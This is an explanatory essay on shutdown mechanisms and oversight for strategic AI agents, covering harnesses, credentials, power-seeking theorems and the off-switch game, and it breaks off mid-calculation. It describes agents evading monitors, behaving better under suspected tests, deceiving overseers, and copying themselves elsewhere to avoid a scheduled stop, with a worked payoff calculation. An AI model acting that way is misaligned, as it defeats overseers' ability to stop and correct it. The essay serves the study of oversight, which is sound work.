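# Preventive oversight and shutdown mechanisms for strategic AI agents

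## What an AI agent is and what keeps it running

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, memory and credentials so it can carry out a task over many steps. Asked to move a dentist's appointment, a chatbot gives instructions, while an agent opens the dentist's website and moves the appointment. An agent's errors can take effect before a person has reviewed them, so somebody has to be able to stop it. An overseer is a person, organisation or automated monitor assigned to watch an agent, with the power to intervene. Oversight is preventive when the overseer can intervene on signs of danger, before serious harm has occurred. A shutdown mechanism is whatever the overseer uses to end the agent's operation, such as a button on a screen, a cancelled password or a switch in a data centre.

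Agency comes in degrees. A workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus definition but settled on four marks of a more agentic system: it pursues more complex goals, works in more complex environments, plans and adapts independently, and acts directly. By these criteria, software that hacks into a computer by itself is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) attributes a little agency even to a robotic vacuum cleaner, but none to programs that only label images or predict the shapes of proteins, because they do nothing beyond making the prediction. The paper observes that, for now, people mostly set the end goal and the agent works out the sub-goals and the plan. Agents are useful because people don't have to specify every step, but this also reduces human control. A driverless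 car, for example, sometimes has to brake before it could consult anyone.

### One task, followed through

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice. An engineer asks an AI agent to find and fix the fault in the billing program, refund the customers and write to them.

The agent is built around a model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. The file does nothing until a company copies the weights into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre. One loaded copy can serve many customers at once, so the shop probably shares its model with many other customers. The company that runs the chips may also keep identical copies running in several places.

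The computation those chips perform is called inference. The model takes in text and continues it, a fragment of a word at a time. Here the text contains the engineer's instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of the task so far. The continuation may be a sentence addressed to the engineer, but more often it is a request in a fixed format, such as a request to open the file that holds the billing code.

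The model cannot open a file itself. Ordinary software around it, which developers call the harness or scaffold, reads the model's request, opens the file, adds the contents to the record and sends the longer record back for another round of inference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page explaining the nonprofit's tests of AI systems, similarly describes the scaffold as the part that gives a model its tools and "manages the interaction loop". The loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or text. Between rounds, the chips do not need to keep any data that the harness could not send again. The record, together with any notes the harness has saved as memory for later sessions, connects the rounds into one continuing job. Anyone with that record, a copy of the weights and a suitable harness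 could resume the job on different machines.

Reading the billing code is fairly harmless, but to do the rest, the agent needs credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that the customer database, payment service and email service require. These credentials determine what the agent can do. It can find out who paid twice with a read-only key, but it needs a key to the payment service to move money. Some harnesses also let a model start further runs and give them part of the work, so that one run repairs the code while another drafts the letters, each perhaps with its own credentials.

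These commands all run on a computer, either the engineer's own or one that the shop rents. If the shop is careful, that computer is a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems so that mistakes stay inside it. How well a sandbox contains an agent depends on how people configure it and on what the agent must reach to do its task. An agent that has to send refunds cannot work in complete isolation. A test setting does not guarantee containment either. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test for overreach that the company built in response.

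*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a framework from the AI company Anthropic that divides an AI agent into model, harness, tools and execution environment. In the shop's case, one company may run the model, another may supply the harness, the payment firm controls one of the tools, and the shop rents the computer from a fourth company.

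### Training, testing and release

Training sets the weights. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of an enormous body of text. Chai and Railton stress that this happens without explicit guidance or pre-programmed rules. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method has improved models most in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

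Developers can train an AI model to comply with a stop order and test how often it does. But its weights contain no readable rule such as "stop when told to" that an engineer could inspect and correct. Training can only make the model tend to comply, so a more dependable off switch has to come from outside the model, in the harness, the credentials or the machines it runs on.

Many models produce a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before they answer or act. An overseer can read it for signs of trouble. The chain of thought is useful evidence, but it is not a reliable record of the model's reasoning. Casper and Mindermann point to research by Anthropic in which the written reasoning did not always match the reasoning behind the model's output.

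An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, often in a sandbox. METR launches six independent runs of each task, about a thousand in all, and then has reviewers look for reward hacks, which are runs that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Deployment is the release of a model into real use. It can begin inside the company that made the model, before any customer has access.

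Developers release models in two ways. With closed weights, the developer keeps the file, or shares it only with chosen cloud companies, and customers send text in and get text back. With open weights, anyone can download the file and run it. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. They describe the release of open weights as irreversible and say users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can stop serving it, but no single party can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

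### What "turning it off" can mean

Halfway through the job in the shop example, the agent has repaired the code and sent 300 refunds, and a second run is writing to customers. The engineer notices that every refund is twice what it should be. She wants to turn the agent off, which could mean at least four things.

The easiest thing for her to stop is a single run. She presses a key, the harness stops sending the record back for inference, and the loop ends. This takes a moment and needs nobody's permission. But the second run may be a separate process, in which case letters with the wrong amounts will keep going out. And if the error comes from a flaw in the model, the same model may be making it for other shops, which her keystroke doesn't affect.

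Stopping every run of the model would stop the wrong refunds at the other shops. Only those who control its inference can do that, which for a closed model means the developer and any cloud company that hosts a copy. It would also end a vast number of harmless runs, and stopping some of them suddenly might itself cause harm. That is a drastic response to wrong refunds, and a developer would want strong grounds for it. For an open-weight model, stopping every run is hardly possible.

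Another approach is to remove the model's access without changing the model itself. Once the payment firm cancels the key, every refund request fails. This works no matter who runs the model or where, and the payment firm does not need to understand AI to do it. However, the agent is still running. Inference continues, the harness passes along each new request, and any other credentials work until someone cancels them too. An agent whose request is refused may well try another way to achieve the same goal.

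Last, someone can switch off the machines. This stops everything running on them, including other people's work, but the agent's job may continue elsewhere. The chips that perform inference and the computer that runs the harness are often in different buildings under different owners. If the data centre performing inference shuts down, the harness can send its next request to another one. If the harness's own computer is switched off, a saved copy of the record is enough to resume the job on a different computer.

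None of these four actions brings the money back. Casper and Mindermann make this point when they define interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the means of doing so. They say developers should build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, should set the thresholds for intervention. Whoever controls the execution environment should halt the agent and, where necessary, undo its effects. An order to "turn the agent off" is therefore incomplete until it names a layer and a party able to act on it, and in an emergency the agent keeps running while people work this out.

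### What agents can do at the end of 2026

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that the leading agents can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents in the company's laboratory that, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The uses OpenAI lists for its GPT-6 Astra model include ordinary computer work such as filling in forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software.

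METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an overseer who expects a week to notice trouble on a week-long task may have a day or less. The estimates also become less certain as the horizon grows. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that early in 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks to the suite.

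Some critics think the headline figure badly overstates what agents do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart gives September's best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for work inside the company, which would be about 12 minutes. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided and failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks that concerned inference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

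Both sides can be right, since METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks with automatic checks, and work inside a company is messier. The critics' argument matters for forecasts of how soon AI will automate research, but it is less reassuring about oversight. An agent that fails at a four-hour task has still issued commands under somebody's credentials, and the agent in the shop endangered the accounts because it was bad at refunds.

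The stop button on a lathe works because nothing in the lathe's operation depends on what the operator is about to do. Whether the same is true of AI agents is an open question. A strategic agent chooses its actions partly by predicting how its overseers will respond, so the prospect of being stopped can change what it does before anyone reaches for the button. What would a mechanism need to work on such an agent across runs, copies, credentials and machines that belong to different owners? And how much would its checks and waits for approval slow down a system that people deploy largely because it is fast?

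## What makes an agent strategic rather than a passive tool

Whether an agent is strategic depends on what it would do if circumstances were different. Suppose the engineer at the online shop reads the agent's log every evening, and it is always accurate. This doesn't show whether the agent would keep it accurate if it predicted that she had stopped reading. To find out, someone has to change that prediction and check whether the log stays accurate.

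### A counterfactual test

That procedure adapts a more general definition of agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would not change shape for a wider pipe.

Their worked example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. With probability 0.75 the mouse reaches the square it chooses, and otherwise it slips into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change goes left, and the switch is evidence that the mouse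 is an agent seeking the cheese. A mouse that doesn't know about the change keeps going right, so the experiment is informative only if the mouse has had a chance to learn about it.

To apply this to oversight, put the overseer's response in the place of the cheese. Keep the task, instructions, tools and credentials fixed, and vary only what the agent predicts its overseers will do. Write R for the predicted response and A for the agent's action. The agent is strategic towards its overseers if, for some pair of responses r₁ and r₂,

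P(A | do(R = r₁)) ≠ P(A | do(R = r₂)),

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the prediction instead of merely observing it. If no such pair exists, the system is a passive tool. A passive tool, like the lathe, can still react once someone presses the button.

Controlling what the agent predicts is the hard part in practice. If an experimenter tells an agent that nobody reads the logs, the agent may not treat the statement as true, and it may also interpret its instructions differently.

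The definition includes a lot of harmless behaviour. An agent is strategic if it asks before sending a large refund because it predicts that the engineer would object, or if it checks its figures twice because it predicts an audit. Even in these cases, the overseer can no longer assume that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching.

Autonomy is separate from strategic behaviour. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which function to run, then whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. An agent at the top could work all night without representing anyone who might intervene, while a chatbot at the bottom could slant its answers depending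 on who it predicts will read them. Chai and Railton likewise treat autonomy as only one of seven dimensions of agency, alongside capacities such as representing the environment and assigning expected values to possible behaviours.

Being strategic is also separate from being capable. A program that predicts protein shapes can outdo every human chemist without modeling its operators, and a weak agent may try to hide a mistake and do it badly. A strategic agent need not be malicious, since it might avoid a shutdown only because it would leave the refunds unfinished. It need not be conscious either, because "prediction" here means any internal estimate of the overseers' response that affects the output, whether or not the agent consciously experiences it. An agent can also be strategic towards parties other than its operators. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines models that plan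 moves for national governments against rival states, and such a model could be entirely passive towards its own operators.

### Borderline cases

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent when taken together. An ordinary thermostat is passive towards the resident who switches it off, because neither the device nor its design depends on a guess about when she will do so.

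A chess program is strategic towards its opponent, since it weighs each move by the replies it allows. Programs for more complex games have even deceived other players. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, promised England its support while secretly arranging an attack with Germany, and how AlphaStar feinted with its troops in the video game StarCraft II. But the chess program's model of the world covers only the game, not the operator who can close the program. It plays the same move whether she means to close it in a minute or leave it running until morning, and more skill at chess would not change that. Language models don't have this protection, because their training text is full of references to operators, logs and shutdowns.

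Some malicious software checks whether it is running on a security analyst's test machine and does nothing harmful if it is. Taken alone, this software is a passive tool, because the check is a fixed rule that it would keep following even if analysts lost all interest in such programs. Its author, however, expected analysts to study the program and block it. As with the thermostat, it makes sense to widen the boundary to include the author, and the program and author together are strategic. An analyst who trusts what the program does on the test machine will be wrong about it whether or not the program itself counts as strategic.

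An AI model could learn to evade a monitor without predicting it. If training penalises the bad actions that the monitor detects, it may reinforce the ones that the monitor misses, much as an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. Such a model is still a passive tool by the definition, even though it evades the monitor. The difference between it and a strategic agent shows up when the overseer changes the mechanism. Selection produces resistance to whatever was present during selection, so an unrelated antibiotic usually works at first, and an unrelated monitor should too. An agent that predicts its overseers might evade a mechanism it has never encountered, if it can work out that the mechanism is there.

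The hardest case to classify is a language-model agent that behaves better when it suspects a test. An agent with this suspicion, called evaluation awareness, may be either strategic or passive. Tests may resemble tidy exercises in the training text, which the model then continues in the same style. The agent may instead predict that the evaluators will retrain or withhold a model that misbehaves, and it is strategic only if this prediction is why it behaves better. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter can keep the signs of a test constant and vary the stated consequences, telling the agent in half the runs that a bad result leads to retraining and in the other half that nobody will read the results.

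A language-model agent can adapt after release even though its weights are frozen, because it reads text as it works and can be told of a change in the middle of a task, much as a person can. This distinguishes it from most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which Kenton and colleagues say would change only with retraining. In those cases, they count the training process as the agent.

### Whether the agent needs real goals

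The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and then asking what it would be rational for it to do. People playing against a chess program naturally ask what it is trying to do, because tracing its calculations would be hopeless. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover.

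The stance is too easy to apply, because any record of past behaviour is consistent with some goal. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, pointed out that one could fit a utility function, a numerical measure of how far outcomes satisfy some goal, to the actions of Google Maps, "as to any set of actions". The counterfactual test is stricter, because one must be able to predict from the supposed goal what the agent will do under conditions that nobody has tried yet.

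Someone designing a shutdown mechanism can treat an agent as though it has goals if doing so predicts its behaviour. If assuming that an agent wants to finish its task leads the designer to predict correctly that it will copy its files elsewhere before a scheduled stop, she has to secure the copies whether or not the agent really wants anything. Whether its goals are real still matters indirectly, because it affects how far such predictions generalise. An agent with a stable goal will look for another route when she closes the first one, whereas an agent that is reproducing a pattern from its training text may not. Experiments can help establish how far the predictions hold.

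People who call AI agents strategic are sometimes accused of anthropomorphism, of reading human motives into a text predictor. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, a field notorious for reading too much into striking episodes. One of the experiments it discusses gave a model a stock portfolio to manage, pressure from management to do better, and an insider tip. When a manager later asked what it had done, the model sometimes concealed its use of the tip. This is a compelling story, but it would be better evidence of strategy with a comparison condition in which the model had reason to expect that the manager would not mind. If the model still concealed the tip, its behavior would look more like a habit picked up from fiction about traders than a strategy.

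In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of very advanced AI usually model it as a rational agent maximising some utility, a model that began as an idealisation of human decision makers. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) objects to talk of rogue machines but grants that AIs still pose risks.

This criticism is a good reason to distrust anecdotes and ask for controls. It applies less to the definition, which doesn't refer to feelings or motives. If an agent avoids a shutdown because it is imitating a character, the shutdown has still failed.

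### Building tools instead of agents

Karnofsky proposed avoiding the problem of strategic agents by not building them. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool displays it, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and lets a person decide. In his Google Maps example, the software scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Because nearly all software separates calculation from execution, or could, Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could also run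 as a tool, and that this would make it far safer.

One reply to Karnofsky was that people would not leave an AI in tool mode. A systems administrator commenting under his post said that people at his work usually wrote a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible. That is roughly what has happened. The separation Karnofsky relied on still exists, because the harness could hold every request until a person approves it. With that check, the engineer in the shop would have seen a list of 300 refunds and might have noticed that they were all double, or she might have approved the list without reading it.

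Displaying an answer is itself an action directed at the person who reads it. Google Maps shows every route in the same format. A more advanced tool might choose among explanations according to how well the user will understand them, or how likely she is to accept them, which requires predicting her response. Because she is also its overseer, choosing explanations this way makes the tool strategic, even though it can act only through a screen. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists similar worries about oracles, AIs that only answer questions. An oracle's answers might steer users towards easy and useless questions, or alter the world to make it easier to predict. Both risks depend on the system gaining something from its future answers, so a tool whose objective covers only the present question is less exposed to them.

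The tool proposal has turned from a forecast into a design choice with drawbacks, though I would not call it refuted. Its best-known recent successor is the non-agentic "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025.

It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without pursuing goals in the world. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This use assumes that other people will keep building agents.

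Mitchell and colleagues distinguish systems by autonomy rather than strategy. They accept semi-autonomous systems and oppose only fully autonomous ones, which can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that risks grow as people cede control, because errors compound and outsiders can hijack an agent. Their example shows that even passive tools can be dangerous. In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and only human cross-checking exposed the false alarm.

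### The argument for assuming strategy

Developers have gone ahead with agents, and an overseer often cannot tell whether a given one is strategic. There is a precautionary argument for designing as if it were:

1. AI agents can model their oversight.
2. Some of them acquire goals that oversight obstructs.
3. Tests cannot reliably show which ones.
4. Wrongly assuming that an agent is passive costs more than wrongly assuming that it is strategic.
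5. So engineers should design shutdown mechanisms as if agents were strategic.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) presents the fullest opposing view, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

The easiest premise to defend is that agents can model their oversight. Models' training text describes monitors and off switches, and an agent can sometimes inspect the computer that logs its actions. The best objection is that a model might describe a monitoring system in detail when asked but never use that knowledge when choosing an action. This is correct, but the premise only concerns what agents can do. Designers have also considered keeping such knowledge from agents, which would be pointless with a passive tool. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn,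 a co-founder of Skype, suggested developing "tripwires", automated mechanisms that would stay hidden from an advanced AI and shut it down if it departed from expected norms.

The premise about goals is more contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system with dangerous goals would get through ordinary adoption. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Such screening catches visible faults but misses an agent that behaves well in small jobs because it predicts the consequences of misbehaving. It also depends on the trial itself being harmless, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a trial. An ordinary goal can also give an agent a reason to avoid being stopped. If its task is to finish the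 refunds by midnight, a stop at eleven obstructs the task, and there are theorems about when avoiding such a stop is the better plan. How many agents acquire goals in this sense is an empirical question, but the argument requires only that some do.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about testing. They accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, but call deception "a mere engineering problem" that defenders can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception, and putting several layers of protection behind the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that, to check whether a detector works, researchers need examples of strategic deception that they are reasonably confident are genuine. But a sufficiently capable schemer would be very hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour, so it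 is unclear where the examples would come from. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may eventually solve this problem. If it does, this premise will no longer hold, and overseers will be able to treat different agents differently.

Let p be the probability that an agent is strategic in a harmful way, L the loss that a stronger mechanism would prevent if the agent is, and C the extra cost of that mechanism. The mechanism is worth having if pL > C, or p > C/L. If the loss would be a thousand times the cost, the mechanism is worth having when p is above 0.1%.

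An obvious objection is that a large enough imagined L can justify anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt estimates of p. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth, until better measurements effectively ruled out an impact. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated harm, especially if they burden people who did nothing wrong or bypass normal government.

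These objections are serious when applied to a ban on releasing models, but much weaker when applied to a better off switch. For most agents, the credentials put a rough limit on L. The shop's agent, for example, can lose what is in the payment account and expose what is in the customer database. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend fail-safes, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and giving each system only the access it needs. The remaining dispute is over how much extra to spend on an agent that might work around those measures, which depends on how much they slow the agent down. Narayanan and Kapoor reject human approval of every action in most settings, because they expect it to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to something faster and less safe.

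Another reason to accept the conclusion does not depend on AI having goals. Mitchell and colleagues warn of hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions take over an agent. The hijacker can predict the overseers, so the agent and the hijacker together are strategic, just like the malware and its author. A mechanism that works only on passive tools would fail against a hijacked agent, even if every model were passive. Designing for strategy therefore does not presume that any particular model is strategic.

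Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework through 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that it is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that recursively improves itself. After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) looked for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. The safety community had largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

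Some people who worry about human extinction would also narrow the argument to agents that outdo the best groups of humans at real-world strategy and have the resources to act on it. By this standard, an agent confined to a perfect simulation has no strategic power, however clever it is, and one on a laptop with no money has very little. This threshold is sensible for the risk of losing control of civilisation, and it supports spending most on the agents with the most skill and access. But it is too high for shutdown mechanisms in general, because an agent only has to get past the person on duty to keep a payment key for one more night.

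## Why an agent pursuing a goal might avoid being stopped

To have a reason to avoid being shut down, an agent needs a goal and some representation of the fact that it will do nothing more towards that goal once it is off. It does not need a survival instinct. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early and influential version of this argument. By a "drive", Omohundro meant a tendency that will appear in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to stay on.

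The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that some means improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The means he listed are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Avoiding shutdown is a special case of self-preservation.

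Existing game-playing programs cannot act to avoid being stopped. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives the example of Google DeepMind's MuZero, which has no information that people could shut it down and no means of preventing them. The instrumental argument applies to agents that represent the off switch and can affect it. It would apply to the online shop's agent if the agent had read that the engineer stops all jobs at eleven and one of its access keys let it start a copy of itself on another computer.

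### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount rate that sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward. The paper examines which policies are optimal for most reward functions, rather than for a single one.

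Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: shutdown, room A or room B. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, but nobody knows which state has which reward. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other four. With ten rooms instead of two, shutdown is best in only one case in eleven. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by staying alive and only one by dying. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

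They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount rate, V\* is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average runs over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In this sense staying on is power-seeking.

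The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely meet these conditions and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They only conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

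The theorems also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore includes training in its model. It assumes that training fixes the agent's rewards only in the states the agent visited. The agent then enters a new state, where it can either shut down or reach some state that it can keep revisiting. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the revisitable state makes a sufficiently patient agent avoid shutdown, and the swapped function is also consistent with training. With many revisitable states there are many such swaps, so if all the reward functions consistent with training are equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

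In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all the ways a model could behave in a new situation are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, because it has learned something about theft. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour stop requests might honour a new kind. This is a good reason to reject equal likelihood, but experiments have to establish how reliably models that honour familiar stop requests will honour new ones.

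His companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), challenges the method of counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms do, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If that conclusion is right, engineers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is shutdown under another description, the conclusion is wrong and counting states is a poor guide. Either way, the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

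### From a useful means to an actual plan

In his thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first.

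Gallow then asks what can be predicted about a perfectly rational agent if its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two actions, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds only three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. None of these is a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Roulette allows more later choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying in the first round.

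The bias towards keeping desires matters more for shutdown, since people often stop an agent in order to change it. Gallow grants that his agent may resist a shutdown of that kind. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this bias, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but the idea probably predicts behaviour better the more chance agents have of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which the shop's agent has no chance of gaining.

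Thorstad's own objection is that agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of his purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He thinks language models have enough moral understanding to be restrained in a similar way. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused. A refusal in conversation is fairly weak evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a task, but the point about multiple goals doesn't depend on this example.

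These objections weaken predictions about an agent whose goals nobody knows. An overseer usually knows more, because somebody assigned the task. Say the shop's agent values finishing the refunds at 100 and expects a 30% chance of being stopped before it finishes. If copying itself to another computer would cut that chance to 10%, copying is worth 20 to it. It will copy itself unless its reasons against copying, including any weight it gives to the engineer's wishes, add up to more than 20. Omohundro's argument explains why copying has value to the agent. Thorstad in effect replies that the agent will usually give more weight than that to the engineer's wishes. Theory alone can't settle which is larger, and the answer may differ from one model to the next.

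An external switch reduces what an agent could gain by evading shutdown. The alternative is to change the agent's preferences so that it has no incentive to evade. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which introduces a method for testing agents with stop requests during recorded tasks, lists a decade of proposals for doing this.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the agent unsure whether its plan is any good. In the game, the agent moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the overseer, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the overseer to allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth U to the overseer, and a switched-off agent is worth 0. The overseer knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it but aims to maximise the overseer's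 payoff.

Acting immediately yields E[U], the expected value of U, and switching off yields 0. A perfect overseer allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, deferring is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

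Suppose the shop's agent is about to send a batch of refunds. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the batch being correct, which is worth +10, and 0.1 to the batch being wrong, which is worth −20.

- Acting yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a perfect overseer yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The difference of 2 is the expected loss that the overseer prevents. This benefit depends on her decision carrying information about U. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would yield 3.5, and the agent would do better to bypass her. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent has to distinguish a person switching it off from a bolt of lightning doing the same.

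Real overseers fall somewhere in between. Let the engineer make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the batch is correct or not. A correct batch now goes out with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e, so deferring yields

0.9 × 10(1 − e) − 0.1 × 20e = 9 − 11e.

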